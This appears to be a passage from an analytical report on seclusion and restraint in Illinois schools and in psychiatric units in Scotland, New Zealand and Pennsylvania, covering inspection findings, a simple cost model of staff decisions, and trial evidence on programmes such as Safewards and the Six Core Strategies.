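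The missing detail leaves a wide margin of uncertainty, as it did in the Dutch study. The share of seclusions without a safety reason would fall to roughly 20 per cent if all of the 8,000 or so vague reports concerned a child who was a real danger, and rise to about 60 per cent if none did. The reporters left out pupils who had gone to the room voluntarily and could leave when they liked, so requests for a quiet place do not inflate the Illinois figure, though they may inflate the Dutch one. But the reporters relied mainly on incident reports, and the Dutch study shows that other notes can reveal a danger that the form omits.

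Still, the Illinois reports are unusually good evidence because staff had little reason to embellish them. Staff wrote them before the investigation, when no state agency reviewed them. A teacher who wanted to justify a seclusion only had to mention a threat. Because so many reports include no threat, staff most likely thought disruption or disobedience was reason enough.

The figures do not represent every school in the state, because the reporters concentrated on districts that had already admitted using seclusion and on special education. To check the districts that had reported no seclusion, they picked 75 of them at random and asked for their incident reports, logs and letters to parents going back to 2015. A zero in federal data can mean that a district secluded nobody or that it failed to report, and only the underlying records can show which. Some parents had already told the reporters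 about seclusion in districts that had not reported any, and ProPublica later wrote in a headline that the federal numbers "don't add up".

In the week of publication, Kevin Rubenstein, who led a statewide group of special-education administrators, told the state board of education that it would hear about more districts that had not reported to the federal government, according to NPR Illinois' *ISBE Asks Families To Report Seclusion, Restraint*. The state later made schools submit figures for past years. The Illinois State Board of Education's *RTO Summary Report* counts 91,470 timeouts and physical restraints involving 10,785 pupils over the school years 2017–18 to 2019–20.

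### What changed once schools had to report danger

The state announced an emergency ban on isolated timeouts soon after the story appeared, then softened it after some schools objected. Under the new rules, schools had to report each incident to the state within 48 hours and say whether pupils or staff had been in imminent danger.

Cohen and Smith Richards (2021) obtained the first data from these reports for *Illinois Schools Secluded and Restrained Children Thousands of Times This Year*. Between July 2020 and late May 2021, schools reported 11,700 physical restraints and about 3,700 timeouts of both kinds. They indicated that a worker was at risk in more than 13,000 of these roughly 15,400 incidents. A pupil may have been in danger in some of the others, so schools reported no danger to anyone in at most 16 per cent.

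That looks like a large improvement, although the two sets of data cover different schools, and the newer one includes private schools and timeouts that were not isolated. In the earlier records, a quarter of restraints and a third of timeouts lacked a safety reason. At those rates, there would have been about 4,200 such incidents in the new reports, but there were at most about 2,400.

The question had also changed. Staff used to describe an incident in their own words, and outsiders later decided whether the description contained a threat. Now staff had to state whether anyone was in danger, knowing that the rules allowed only one answer. The figures would improve if a teacher stopped shutting children away for talking back, but they would also improve if the teacher carried on and reported a danger each time. A teacher who did that might not be lying, since an adult in the middle of a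 struggle with a child can easily feel at risk.

In a normal year, the totals might help separate these explanations. If staff had stopped using unjustified restraint, the total should fall while the number of incidents recorded as involving danger stays about the same. The total should stay the same, and the number recorded as involving danger should rise, if staff had only changed what they wrote. The total fell from more than 28,000 in 2019–20, but it probably would have fallen anyway because many schools had closed their buildings during the pandemic.

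Other evidence suggests conduct had not changed everywhere. After the original story, state investigators found illegal seclusion in six of the eight districts they examined. In 2021 Illinois banned locked seclusion and tightened the limits on other timeouts and restraint. The following August, the state board checked Chicago's public schools and found the district was continually reporting violations of the new law, according to Chalkbeat's *Chicago Public Schools violating state law on use of restraint, timeout*.

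The Illinois General Assembly's *105 ILCS 5/2-3.130* now also requires sanctions for schools that report late, leave out detail or fail to report. This should reduce the number of missing records, but staff could still give false reasons for using restraint. To find out whether the danger was real, someone would have to compare a sample of the reports with evidence that doesn't depend on the staff's word, such as video or the pupil's account.

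## Why does a safety measure come to serve convenience and obedience?

In 2026, watchdogs in Scotland and New Zealand reported on two secure units where staff had confined patients for reasons other than immediate danger. Inspectors spoke to patients and staff as well as reading files, so they did not rely only on the reasons staff had recorded. At the Scottish hospital, the main cause was a shortage of nurses. The New Zealand ward is harder to explain, because its restrictions were more extreme even though some patients had three or four staff each.

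### Confined by day at the State Hospital

The State Hospital at Carstairs, Scotland's only high-security psychiatric hospital, had 111 patients in January 2026. When too few nurses are on duty, staff keep patients in their bedrooms during the day, which the hospital calls daytime confinement.

The Mental Welfare Commission for Scotland protects the rights of people with mental illness and visits the wards where they live. In *Mental Welfare Commission recommends urgent action to reduce and eliminate routine daytime confinement* (October 2026), it defines daytime confinement as resulting from staffing and operational pressures, not from the patient's own risk or clinical needs. It treats seclusion as a separate measure, which staff may impose after assessing the individual. In both cases the patient has to stay in a room, so a study that counted only what hospitals call seclusion could miss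 daytime confinement. Because daytime confinement by definition has no individual safety reason, it avoids the difficulty with the Dutch and Finnish files, where it was hard to tell whether such a reason existed.

The Mental Welfare Commission for Scotland had worried about staffing at the hospital for years. In November 2018 it found that emergency budget measures had reduced the workforce and stretched resources, according to AOL's *Patients at Carstairs State Hospital impacted by low staff numbers* (2018). It commented on daytime confinement after visits in 2022, 2023 and 2024. By May 2025 the problem seemed nearly solved. Patients told the Commission (2025) that staff numbers had improved and that their ward had not needed daytime confinement recently. Managers planned to end the practice by 1 October.

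The hospital then opened a unit for women, which drew nurses away from the men's wards. The Mental Welfare Commission for Scotland's *Report on announced visit to: The State Hospital, Arran and Iona Hubs* (2026) records that staff confined patients for 2,000 hours in December 2025. Visitors returned to other wards in March and found a "marked increase" in confinement. The Commission's *Report on announced visit to: The State Hospital, Lewis and Mull Hubs* (2026) calls the practice harmful and tells managers to eliminate it.

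The hours of confinement kept rising, from 2,844 in March to 3,512.75 in April and 6,049 in May, according to the June papers for the State Hospitals Board for Scotland's *Board Meeting* (2026). May's total averages about an hour and three-quarters a day for each of 111 patients. In July the Commission visited unannounced for more than a day and found no progress.

The hospital has not defended daytime confinement as good care. In January, managers told the Commission that they used it only as a last resort to cover staffing gaps. In June, the State Hospitals Board for Scotland restated its commitment to ending the practice and blamed the slow progress on the loss of staff to the women's unit. The board had agreed to recruit to 105 per cent of normal staffing, but about ten nursing posts were still empty at the end of May. The hospital upheld 12 of the 14 complaints about confinement it received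 in the latest period.

When a high-security ward has too few nurses, keeping patients in their rooms may well prevent injuries that evening. But the danger then comes from short staffing, and locking the doors confines every patient, including any who have been calm for years. Adding a nurse would be the least restrictive alternative. A charge nurse can't find one at short notice, but the board and the Scottish Government can pay for more. At the board's April meeting, the finance director said the government had confirmed £3.1 million for the women's unit but not the increase the board had asked for. By June, the government had agreed to additional funding.

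### Ward 10A at Wakari Hospital

Ward 10A in Dunedin was a medium-security ward for adults with intellectual disabilities who had been involved in offending. It had 12 bedrooms and, in March 2026, five patients. That month, eight staff from New Zealand's Ombudsman, who inspects places of detention under a UN treaty against torture, spent four days there. The Office of the Ombudsman's *OPCAT Summary of concerns and urgent recommendations* (2026) reports their findings.

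Staff had kept one patient locked in a bedroom almost constantly for at least 18 months. At the time of the visit, they were opening the door for 90 seconds a day, up from 30. The Ombudsman considered this might amount to prolonged solitary confinement.

Staff also made basic needs depend on behaviour. One patient lost access to the toilet while in seclusion. Staff told a patient that they could see a dentist only if their behaviour stabilised, and another had to follow staff directions to spend their own money. Staff moved a patient to the seclusion room using a mat designed for evacuating disabled people from fires, and the patient appeared to have friction burns from it. Inspectors also found several instances where staff may have given sedatives and other drugs without consent, which the law allows only in limited circumstances.

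In a July press release, *Serious failures at adult intellectual disability inpatient ward in Dunedin* (Office of the Ombudsman, 2026), Chief Ombudsman John Allen said inspectors had found "compelling evidence of punitive and coercive treatment". He also described the findings as allegations and asked the Ministry of Health to arrange an independent investigation into whether abuse had occurred. The ministry set up an inquiry, due to finish within six months of starting. Health New Zealand, which runs the hospital, accepted all the Ombudsman's recommendations. It removed the mat, began reviewing patients' medication and decided to close the ward. Phil Grady, its national director of mental health and addictions, said the agency took patient safety "very seriously", according to News Wire's *Wakari Hospital report finds a patient was locked in a bedroom for 18 months* (2026).

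Inspectors had already reported shortcomings in Ward 10A in 2014, and many remained when they returned unannounced in May 2021. In their report, published in February 2022, they said the building was unfit for its purpose. In October 2025 they visited for two days to check on a planned refurbishment. It was still mostly at the planning stage, and they noticed that several patients were heavily restricted. They asked Health New Zealand for information, and its answer in December confirmed a high level of restriction, so they made the longer visit in March.

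These visits allow a rough comparison over time. The Office of the Ombudsman's press release about the earlier inspection, *Chief Ombudsman gravely concerned by ‘volatile’ environment at intellectual disability facility*, says that a patient was barricaded in their room and that staff put a face mask on a patient during a restraint. It also says that patients could lock their own doors and that staff did not lock them in at night. A few years later, one patient was behind a locked door almost all day, which was far stricter than the ward's norm in 2021. But the ward may have been housing different people by then, so this is weaker evidence of drift than the monthly totals at Carstairs.

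### How shortages feed on themselves

The State Hospital provides unusually clear evidence that control can replace scarce staff, because confinement there fell when staff numbers improved in early 2025 and rose again once the women's unit needed nurses. By April 2026, only three of the unit's six beds were occupied, but it still needed more than its planned staffing on every shift.

The Commission noted in January that patients across the hospital had also become more acutely ill. In November, Mesquita (2026) reported in *Hundreds of injuries as restraint use soars* that restraint was rising steeply there too. Sicker patients would need more nursing, which may explain some of the shortage, but their illness would not give staff a safety reason to confine the other patients. Long hours in a bedroom could also make people more likely to lash out, so the confinement itself may have caused some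 of the extra restraint.

The arrangement counts as convenience use if we judge by effects, as CMS does for American nursing homes, because it saves work that the hospital did not have the staff to do. Nobody on these wards would call it convenient, however. One member of staff told the Commission that the shortage was "the worst it has been in 30 years".

Confinement can also prolong the nursing shortage that leads to it. At the State Hospital, non-nursing staff told the Commission they had to cover nursing work and cancel group sessions. One patient said that daytime confinement was "preventing my move to one of the recovery wards". Patients who get less treatment are likely to recover more slowly and so spend longer on wards that need many nurses.

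The same trap is easier to see at Wakari. A four-bed cottage next to Ward 10A, designed for patients returning to the community, had been empty since the pandemic. Staff said they could not open it because some patients on the ward needed three or four staff each. The Office of the Ombudsman thought the cottage looked like a better place for those patients, and several staff agreed. The ward was therefore using the staff who could have run a less restrictive alternative.

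### Blame, and behaviour that staff treat as danger

Staff may also restrain people because they expect blame for an injury they failed to prevent, and little or none for a restraint that nobody needed. There is little direct evidence of this at either hospital. The Ombudsman did conclude that Ward 10A seemed to prioritise containing people over rehabilitating them, in order to minimise the immediate risk of physical harm. Staff might well run a ward this way because they feared blame for injuries, but they might also do so because they sincerely believed their patients were dangerous.

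Harm to staff and harm to patients lead to different paperwork. British employers must tell the national safety regulator about any injury at work that keeps an employee off for more than seven days. The State Hospital reported 19 of these in 2025–26, along with one injury in a more serious category. When a patient is kept behind a locked door for an afternoon, the hospital adds the hours to a total it reports to its own board. The Commission also examines this practice, but only when it visits.

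A case at another New Zealand facility suggests how an injury can lead to long periods of tighter control. According to the NZ Herald, the Ombudsman called in 2014 for changes to the care of a man known as Client A. Inspectors found him in the same small bedroom in 2017, after more than five years there, and again in 2020. His isolation had become stricter after assaults on two staff members in 2019. The assaults were evidence of danger, so some extra caution was reasonable, but they cannot explain the years of isolation before them. Other facilities had also shown that they could respond without seclusion.

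Staff at Ward 10A seemed to judge patients' present danger by their past behaviour. Some patients apparently could not go outdoors because of things they had done several months earlier. Inspectors found no sign that staff were assessing these patients' risk from day to day, and the Ombudsman thought staff were assuming a high risk from information that might be out of date. Without daily assessment, a patient who has calmed down has no way to show it.

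Other conditions on the ward had no obvious connection with danger. Letting someone buy things with their own money does not put anyone at risk, so withholding this until they follow directions is compliance use. Staff could reasonably reward good behaviour with extra privileges, as is common in behavioural treatment, but using a toilet or seeing a dentist is not an extra privilege. Withholding these could even provoke the behaviour that staff wanted to stop, since a patient who needs a dentist may be in pain and harder to calm.

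Once staff treat obedience as the sign that a patient is safe, any refusal starts to look like a risk. A patient who bangs on a locked door may be protesting that it is locked, but staff can take the banging as a reason to keep it locked. This probably happened at Ward 10A, though that is an inference, because the Ombudsman documented the conditions and the missing risk assessments but not how staff interpreted refusals.

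### Who keeps the record, and who chooses the words

The staff who restrain a patient usually also write the record of it, so they can leave out anything that would count against them. Inspectors at a psychiatric unit in New Zealand found that staff had not recorded some periods of seclusion, according to the Whanganui Chronicle. The inspectors had seen one of these, when staff left a patient locked in the seclusion room. The official record showed ten seclusions in six months, and without the inspection nobody outside the unit would have known that this number was too low.

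Ward 10A's records had gaps as well. Inspectors could not tell how the evacuation mat had been formally approved as a means of restraint. Staff also seemed to have made little effort to ask patients how restraint and seclusion had affected them, so the files contained little about the harm. A manager who read only the files would have had little reason to step in, though none of this proves that staff were hiding anything.

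Accurate records are not enough either. The State Hospital counted its hours of daytime confinement and reported them to its board about every two months. By April 2026 its clinicians had also written to the chair about the effect on patients. But in June the board received the May figures together with the annual report of its clinical governance committee, which oversees the quality of care. The committee wrote that it had noted "no areas of concern" during 2025–26, a year that included December's 2,000 hours of daytime confinement.

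Another paper for the same meeting shows how a summary can hide a problem in the data. The hospital's risk team wrote that full ward closures due to staffing had fallen significantly from previous years. Its table shows 278 closures in 2023–24, 23 in 2024–25 and 81 in 2025–26. The statement is true in comparison with 2023–24, but closures had more than tripled since 2024–25.

Staff can also describe a restriction as helping the patient, as Dutch staff did when they justified some seclusions by an expected benefit. The State Hospital encourages patients to spend time alone in their bedrooms under a voluntary scheme called "Room for You". From what patients and staff said, it seemed to the Commission that the hospital was offering the scheme to cope with its staffing levels. Managers disputed this and said the scheme gave people time to relax away from the day room.

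Both accounts could be right. Some patients probably do want an hour's quiet, and the hospital also needs fewer nurses in the day room while they have it. Comparing the hours of "Room for You" with the rota could help show whether patients choose it for the rest. If they do, they should take it about as often on well-staffed days as on short-staffed ones. It would also matter what happened to patients who refused.

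Ward 10A's practice of opening the patient's door for 90 seconds a day raises a similar problem. Gradually exposing someone to a place they find hard to bear is a recognised treatment, and inspectors thought the door opening was an attempt at this. The Office of the Ombudsman judged that such small steps were unlikely to achieve much while the patient was locked in for the rest of the day. The last extension added a minute, and at that rate staff would need 59 more to reach an hour. A plan like this lets a ward say it is treating isolation while the isolation continues almost unchanged.

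### A model of the decision

A simple model shows how these pressures can combine. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that restraining a patient costs staff an amount *c* in effort and paperwork. Leaving the patient free costs them effort *a*, because someone has to watch and talk to the patient. It also exposes them to blame if something goes wrong. If the chance of harm is *p* and the blame for it would be *L*, their expected blame is *pL*. Staff who consider only their own costs will restrain the patient when

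*a* + *pL* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > (*c* − *a*)/*L*.

If *c* is 2, *a* is 1 and *L* is 100, the threshold is (2 − 1)/100, so staff restrain anyone whose chance of causing harm is above 1 per cent. If two nurses call in sick and *a*, the effort of managing without restraint, rises to 3, the threshold becomes (2 − 3)/100, which is below zero. Staff will then restrain a patient who poses no risk, because restraint is less work even when they have no blame to fear.

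The calculation so far leaves out the patient's suffering. If staff count that suffering, *h*, against restraint, the threshold rises to (*c* + *h* − *a*)/*L*. The table uses an *h* of 30.

| | Normal staffing (*a* = 1) | Shortage (*a* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff ignore harm to the patient | 1% | Below zero: staff restrain at any risk |
| Staff count harm to the patient (*h* = 30) | 31% | 29% |

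The shortage lowers the threshold by two percentage points in both rows. If staff ignore the patient's suffering, that drop is enough for them to restrain patients who pose no danger, but if they count it, the shortage hardly changes whom they restrain. A ward whose staff give little weight to patients' suffering can therefore look well run for years, until it runs short of nurses.

The other causes fit into the same formula:

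- Doubling *L* to 200, perhaps after a scandal over an assault, halves the thresholds for normal staffing to 0.5 and 15.5 per cent.
- Staff who see resistance as danger overestimate *p*, so they restrain people whose true risk is below the threshold.
- If staff feel the cost of the patient's suffering only when an outsider discovers it, and outsiders discover one case in ten, *h* shrinks from 30 to an expected 3. The thresholds fall to 4 per cent normally and 2 per cent in a shortage.
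- Staff who believe that restraint is good for the patient will count *h* as a benefit. If they value that benefit at 5, the threshold is below zero even with a full team.

The model can't be used to decide when staff should restrain someone. A patient with a 25 per cent chance of seriously injuring another person is below the 31 per cent threshold, but most people would want staff to step in. The threshold is so high because *L* measures the blame staff would face rather than the injury to the victim, which could matter far more. The model also includes only two choices, whereas a nurse might sit with the patient or move them somewhere quieter. It assumes that staff weigh the consequences of each choice, but many restraints happen in seconds. The model could be adapted to anyone with the power to restrict others, including an AI developer, but the consequences would have to be estimated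 again.

The model fits the State Hospital at Carstairs better than Ward 10A at Wakari. At Carstairs, confinement moved with *a*, as the model predicts. At Wakari, *a* was high because staff believed that some patients needed several people with them at all times. If that belief was out of date, as it seems to have been for the patients kept indoors, hiring more nurses would not have corrected it, and staff would have had to reassess *p*.

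Under the model, a hospital could also limit restraint by making it more burdensome for those who order it. If a senior manager had to approve every restraint and this raised *c* from 2 to 4, the threshold during the shortage would return to 1 per cent. By April 2026 the State Hospitals Board for Scotland had introduced a similar approval process for daytime confinement, but the hours of confinement rose in both April and May. Charge nurses complained that waiting for approval delayed action, and managers agreed to refine the process. Approval may prevent confinement that staff could avoid with some effort, but when a ward has too few nurses to open safely, a senior manager has little choice except to agree.

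## Do programmes to reduce restraint work, and are wards still safe?

Hospitals that tried to reduce restraint have usually succeeded, and most have not reported more violence as a result. Fernández-Costa, Gómez-Salgado and colleagues (2020) reached this conclusion in *Alternatives to the Use of Mechanical Restraints in the Management of Agitation*, a review of 21 studies, though they also called for better trials. It is harder to tell how much of the reduction the programmes caused, because most hospitals changed many things at once and few studies included wards that carried on as before.

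### The Six Core Strategies

The best-known programme is the Six Core Strategies, which the US association of state mental health directors published in the 2000s. Each strategy addresses a different cause of overuse. Pennsylvania's state hospitals, which organised many of their changes around the six, provide good examples.

Leadership means that senior managers make reduction a goal and respond when staff restrain someone. This corrects the lopsided blame that staff face, because a nurse now has to answer for an unnecessary restraint as well as for an injury. In 1997 Charles Curie, who ran Pennsylvania's state hospitals, announced that seclusion and restraint represented "treatment failure". He banned neither practice, but *Pennsylvania State Hospital System's Seclusion and Restraint Reduction Program* (Smith, Davis and colleagues, 2005) credits him with ending the arguments between clinicians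 and administrators over whether to reduce seclusion and restraint.

The second strategy is to collect data and use it. Restraint easily becomes a default when nobody outside the ward sees how often it happens. Pennsylvania published monthly figures for its hospitals, and by 2006 it was also emailing alerts about patients staff had repeatedly restrained. Through these alerts, the state asked each patient's team to meet and revise the treatment plan, according to *Correlation Between Reduction of Seclusion and Restraint and Assaults by Patients* (2014).

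Workforce training teaches staff to notice distress early and talk a patient down. It is meant for staff who treat any refusal as a danger or know no other way to respond. Training alone may not be enough. *An Evidence-Based Educational Intervention for Reducing Coercive Measures in Psychiatric Hospitals* describes the evidence on staff education as inconclusive when explaining why Finnish researchers ran another trial.

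Tools for reducing restraint include checklists that score a patient's risk of violence, quiet "comfort rooms", and lists of patients whom staff must not restrain, for example because they have brittle bones. The checklists help staff correct out-of-date beliefs about who is dangerous. Fernández-Costa and colleagues describe a 2008 trial in which wards that used a checklist had 41 per cent fewer violent events and used coercive measures 27 per cent less. A later Danish trial on 15 units also found less violence with the same checklist, but the difference was not statistically significant.

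Hospitals also give patients, former patients and relatives a role in running the programme. Staff who rarely hear what restraint is like may give little weight to the suffering it causes. By 1995 Pennsylvania had assigned an independent advocate to every state hospital.

Finally, staff hold a debriefing after each episode to work out what led to it, and a separate one with the patient once he or she is calm. Having to explain every use makes it harder for restraint to become routine, and the debriefings add work for the staff who order it.

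None of the six strategies supplies more nurses, which is what the State Hospital in Scotland mainly lacked.

### Thirty years in Pennsylvania

Three papers follow Pennsylvania's state hospitals from 1990 to 2020. The table shows episodes per 1,000 patient-days on wards for people committed through civil rather than criminal proceedings.

| Year | Seclusion | Mechanical restraint | Physical restraint |
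|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 4.2 | 3.5 | Not studied |
| 2000 | 0.3 | 1.2 | Not studied |
| 2001 | 0.21 | 0.37 | No reliable data |
| 2003 | 0.07 | 1.08 | 2.28 |
| 2010 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.54 |
| 2011 | Below 0.01 | 0.14 | 1.84 |
| 2020 | 0 | 0 | 1.88 |

The 1990s figures are averages of individual patients' rates, while the later ones are total episodes divided by total patient-days. Some of the apparent drop between 2000 and 2001 may therefore come from the change of method.

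Episodes also became much shorter in the 1990s. The average seclusion fell from 10.8 hours to 1.3, and the average mechanical restraint from 11.9 hours to 1.9. Allentown State Hospital created response teams of seven volunteers, who left their normal duties when a crisis broke out and tried to calm the patient. Between 1998 and 2000 they resolved 70 per cent of crises without a restrictive measure. Over the decade the state also moved more than 1,600 long-stay patients into the community, and doctors began prescribing a new generation of antipsychotic drugs. Smith and colleagues could not say which change was responsible for the declines.

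Staffing improved too. In 1990 a typical ward had one nurse and three aides for 36 patients during the day, or one member of staff for every nine patients. By 2000 it had two nurses and four aides for 32, or about one for every five. Pennsylvania therefore added staff on its wards in the 1990s, when most of the reduction in seclusion and restraint took place, although the advocacy group Mental Health America says the state achieved the reduction without doing so. The group's claim may be true of the 2000s, when staffing on a typical ward changed little.

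The decline was also less steady than the papers' summaries suggest. Mechanical restraint nearly tripled between 2001 and 2003 before it fell again, which a comparison of 2001 with 2010 does not show. *Effects of Ending the Use of Seclusion and Mechanical Restraint* records that the hospitals last used seclusion in July 2013 and mechanical restraint in September 2015. It also reports a fall in physical restraint, but measures it from a peak in 2013. In the civil hospitals, the rate in 2020 was almost the same as in 2011.

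Staff still hold patients about as often as before, but for less time. In 2005 the state limited each hold to ten minutes, and in 2017 the hospitals began cutting the limit to three. The average hold in the civil hospitals fell from 6.4 minutes in 2011 to 2.4 in 2020.

About a third of the holds in the civil hospitals followed recorded aggression, meaning a verbal or physical threat that may not have been an immediate danger. Staff restrained someone after about 21 per cent of assaults on staff but only 4 per cent of assaults on other patients. Many fights between patients may have been minor or ended before staff arrived. Still, the gap resembles the Finnish finding that seclusion and restraint lasted longer after attacks on staff than after attacks on patients.

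From 2015 to 2020, doctors in the civil hospitals ordered emergency, one-off doses of psychiatric drugs about 18 times per 1,000 patient-days, roughly ten times the rate of physical holding. The medication rate did not rise over that period, but the paper has no civil figures for 2011 to 2014, so it can't show whether drugs partly replaced straps in those years.

### Trials with comparison wards

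Pennsylvania's programme had no comparison group, so we cannot know what would have happened without it. Putkonen and colleagues (2013) included one in a Finnish trial of the Six Core Strategies. They randomly assigned two of four high-security wards for men with psychotic illnesses to the programme and the other two to usual care. This was a cluster-randomised trial, which randomises whole wards instead of individual patients. Staff and patients on the programme wards trained for six months and then applied the strategies under supervision for another six.

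Time in seclusion or restraint fell from 110 to 56 hours per 100 patient-days on the programme wards, but rose from 133 to 150 hours on the other two wards. Violence fell from 1.1 to 0.4 incidents per 100 patient-days on the programme wards, and from 0.1 to 0.0 on the others.

Staff had good reason to regard these men as dangerous, so it is impressive that the programme wards halved the time without more violence. But four wards is a very small sample. The two groups also started with very different levels of violence, and one difficult patient arriving or leaving could change a ward's figures a great deal.

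#### Safewards in London

Safewards is a set of ten small changes to how nurses and patients treat each other, meant to prevent the flashpoints that lead to restraint. For example, nurses say something good about each patient when they hand over to the next shift, and they look out for bad news a patient may be about to receive. Patients and staff share harmless facts about themselves, such as their favourite films, in a folder in the day room. The ward keeps a box of calming objects, and nurses reassure everyone after a frightening incident.

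Bowers, James and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing conflict and containment rates on acute psychiatric wards*, tested the Safewards package on 31 wards in 15 hospitals in and around London. Sixteen wards adopted Safewards, and the other 15 received a programme to improve staff health, with pedometers and healthy snacks. The researchers told both groups to expect less conflict, so that optimism alone would not favour Safewards.

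At the end of each shift, the nurse in charge counted incidents of 22 kinds of conflict, from verbal abuse to attempted suicide, and uses of eight kinds of containment, including restraint, seclusion, forced medication and close observation. Compared with the health programme, Safewards reduced conflict by 15 per cent and containment by 23.2 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 9.9 to 35.5 per cent). The original abstract gave the fall in containment as 26.4 per cent. Bowers, James and colleagues (2016) corrected this in a *Corrigendum* the following year, but later papers still repeat the original figure.

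Both reductions apply only to shifts with at least one incident. Safewards wards were no more likely than the other wards to have a shift without any containment.

The missing data are a bigger problem. In the final eight weeks, nurses failed to return 57 per cent of the shift reports on Safewards wards and 55 per cent on the others. If nurses skipped the form on their worst shifts, the results would look too good, but this would favour Safewards only if it happened more on those wards. Bowers and colleagues calculated that the benefit for containment would disappear if the extra missing shifts on Safewards wards had averaged one more containment event than the shifts with reports. The average at the start of the trial was only about 1.3 per shift, so the missing shifts would have had to be much worse than usual, which seems unlikely but is possible on a busy acute ward.

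#### Sweden and Germany

*Exploring the Impact of Safewards on Aggression and Coercion* (Karlsson, Björkdahl and colleagues, 2026) compared nine Swedish wards that adopted Safewards with nine similar wards that did not. The researchers did not assign the wards at random. They found no statistically significant change in coercion or aggression. In the second year, the rate of coercive measures on Safewards wards was 31 per cent lower than the comparison wards' trend would predict, but the confidence interval ran from 63 per cent lower to 29 per cent higher.

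That range includes the London result, so the Swedish study doesn't contradict it. The wards also adopted only two to five of the ten changes. But the apparent fall disappeared in a check that excluded patients with exceptionally many coercive measures. This check covered only 13 of the 18 wards, so the different mix of wards may partly explain the result. Either way, the 31 per cent figure is too fragile to be encouraging.

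A German trial called PreVCo tried to put the country's clinical guideline on preventing coercion into practice, aiming to reduce coercion without increasing assaults. *Implementation of guidelines on prevention of coercion and violence* explains that researchers condensed the guideline's 83 recommendations into 12 for the trial, which randomised 55 wards. Half began in autumn 2020 with help from outside consultants, and the rest waited a year and served as the comparison. *Barriers and Facilitators*, a later paper on the lessons of the trial, still describes the evidence as inconsistent on whether complex programmes such as Safewards and the Six Core Strategies work in daily practice.

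### How much of the improvement is real?

Most of the other evidence comes from comparing a hospital before and after a programme. Bowers and colleagues found 103 such evaluations that relied on official statistics. Only 20 studies had control groups, and only five earlier trials were randomised. The evidence from emergency departments is also weak. Lee, Lown and colleagues (2024), in *Scoping review of interventions that reduce mechanical restraint in the emergency department*, judged 12 of 13 studies to be at high risk of bias.

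Regression to the mean can distort these comparisons. The amount of restraint on a ward varies from year to year, and managers are most likely to start a programme after an unusually bad year. The next year will probably be better even if the programme does nothing. Allentown, for example, introduced its response teams in the year its use of seclusion and restraint peaked. *Methods and Strategies for Reducing Seclusion and Restraint* (Perers, Bäckström and colleagues, 2021) describes three US children's facilities that adopted the Six Core Strategies when their use of restrictive measures was high, and then reported reductions of 62 to 86 per cent. Regression to the mean probably explains some of those reductions, but it cannot explain why Pennsylvania's hospitals went on to give up seclusion altogether.

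The people who run a programme usually also count its results, so better figures may partly reflect changed records, as in the Illinois schools. Staff can also overstate how well they followed the programme. In London, staff put their use of the Safewards changes at 89 per cent in a questionnaire, but researchers who visited the wards saw evidence of only 38 per cent.

That low figure could mean that Safewards would work better if wards adopted all of it, or that the improvement might have come from something other than the ten changes, such as the staff's expectations. Staff on the Safewards wards were somewhat more likely to believe that they had the real treatment. In Sydney, where most wards chose to introduce all ten changes, Dickens, Tabvuma and Frost (2020), in *Safewards*, found that containment fell by 12 per cent, about half the London figure, and conflict fell by 23 per cent. But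 Sydney had no comparison wards, and the starting levels were different, so these results can't show which explanation is right.

Trials may also take place on wards where change is easier. The London trial excluded wards that had two or more of three problems: no permanent manager, a temporary consultant in sole charge, and more than 30 per cent of nursing posts empty. Whittington and colleagues warn that researchers often develop these programmes in idealised settings and overlook obstacles such as budget cuts. A ward with a severe shortage of nurses might benefit much less from Safewards, because staff need time to talk to patients.

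#### When the programme ends

Improvements can also disappear after a programme ends. In the Netherlands, a separate study by Vruwink and colleagues (2021) found more seclusions in the seven years after a national reduction programme ended. Perers and colleagues describe an American children's unit that withdrew its behavioural programme of rewards, time-outs and parent training. Seclusions, restraints and holds then rose from 17 to 65 per 1,000 patient-days, and the use of as-needed drugs for agitation roughly tripled.

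The children's unit is hard to explain because other units reduced restraint by abandoning similar systems of rewards and penalties. One of those units had been secluding and restraining children at twice the state average while making their privileges depend on obedience. The method a ward adopts may matter less than whether staff have a shared plan for what to do before a crisis.

Pennsylvania is the main evidence that a reduction can continue after its leaders leave. Five people held Curie's post between 1990 and 2000, and the hospitals continued to reduce seclusion after he left in 2001. By then the limits were in state policy, and outsiders could see any increase in the monthly reports. Mechanical restraint rose between 2001 and 2003, after his departure, but the paper does not explain the rise and the timing may be a coincidence.

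### Do staff get hurt?

Many staff expect restraint reduction to put them in danger. In Pennsylvania, some clinicians argued that hospitals would become more violent without seclusion and restraint. Their fear is understandable. In a Norwegian study that Smith and colleagues cite, most staff believed these measures calmed patients, and 70 per cent said patients had assaulted them.

At least one study supports them. Khadivi and colleagues (2004) followed three acute wards for 12 months and found that patients became more violent towards others when seclusion and restraint decreased. Staff on acute wards also object that Pennsylvania's experience may not apply to them. Its state hospitals took patients whom local hospitals had already treated, and in the 2000s half of the patients had lived there for more than two years. Nurses on an acute ward may have met a patient only that morning, so they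 know less about what will provoke him.

The London trial is the best answer to that objection, because it took place on acute wards and conflict fell. But its measure of conflict counted violence together with much milder events, so the result does not directly show that fewer nurses were hurt.

Pennsylvania's evidence on staff injuries is weaker than its reputation suggests. Smith and colleagues had data only for 1998 to 2000, after most of the reduction had happened. Injuries that kept staff off work rose from 0.10 to 0.13 per 1,000 patient-days, and those needing only first aid rose from 0.21 to 0.23, but neither change was statistically significant. The figures came from compensation claims, which are probably more reliable than ward reports. But they don't cover the steepest reductions, from 1993 to 1997, so we can't tell from them whether injuries rose then.

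Later data are better. From September 2003 to the end of 2010, the rate of assaults causing injury did not change significantly for either staff or patients. The next table shows incidents of all kinds per 1,000 patient-days in the civil hospitals over the following decade.

| | 2011 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assaults on staff | 1.92 | 2.04 | 1.90 |
| Assaults on other patients | 6.51 | 6.49 | 6.73 |
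| Threats (recorded as aggression) | 3.41 | 4.65 | 0.67 |
| Self-injury | 2.77 | 3.48 | 0.22 |

Assaults hardly changed while the hospitals gave up mechanical restraint. The paper concludes that every safety measure improved or stayed the same, but for threats and self-injury that conclusion depends heavily on the 2020 figures. By 2019, threats had risen by 36 per cent and self-injury by 26 per cent. Both then fell sharply in 2020, while assaults stayed level. The paper suggests that the pandemic may have affected behaviour, but a change in what staff recorded seems at least as likely to explain the fall.

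The rise in self-injury before 2020 deserves more attention than it has received, because a hospital that monitors only assaults could miss patients who hurt themselves. The figures varied from year to year, so the rise may be noise, and no evidence links it to the end of mechanical restraint.

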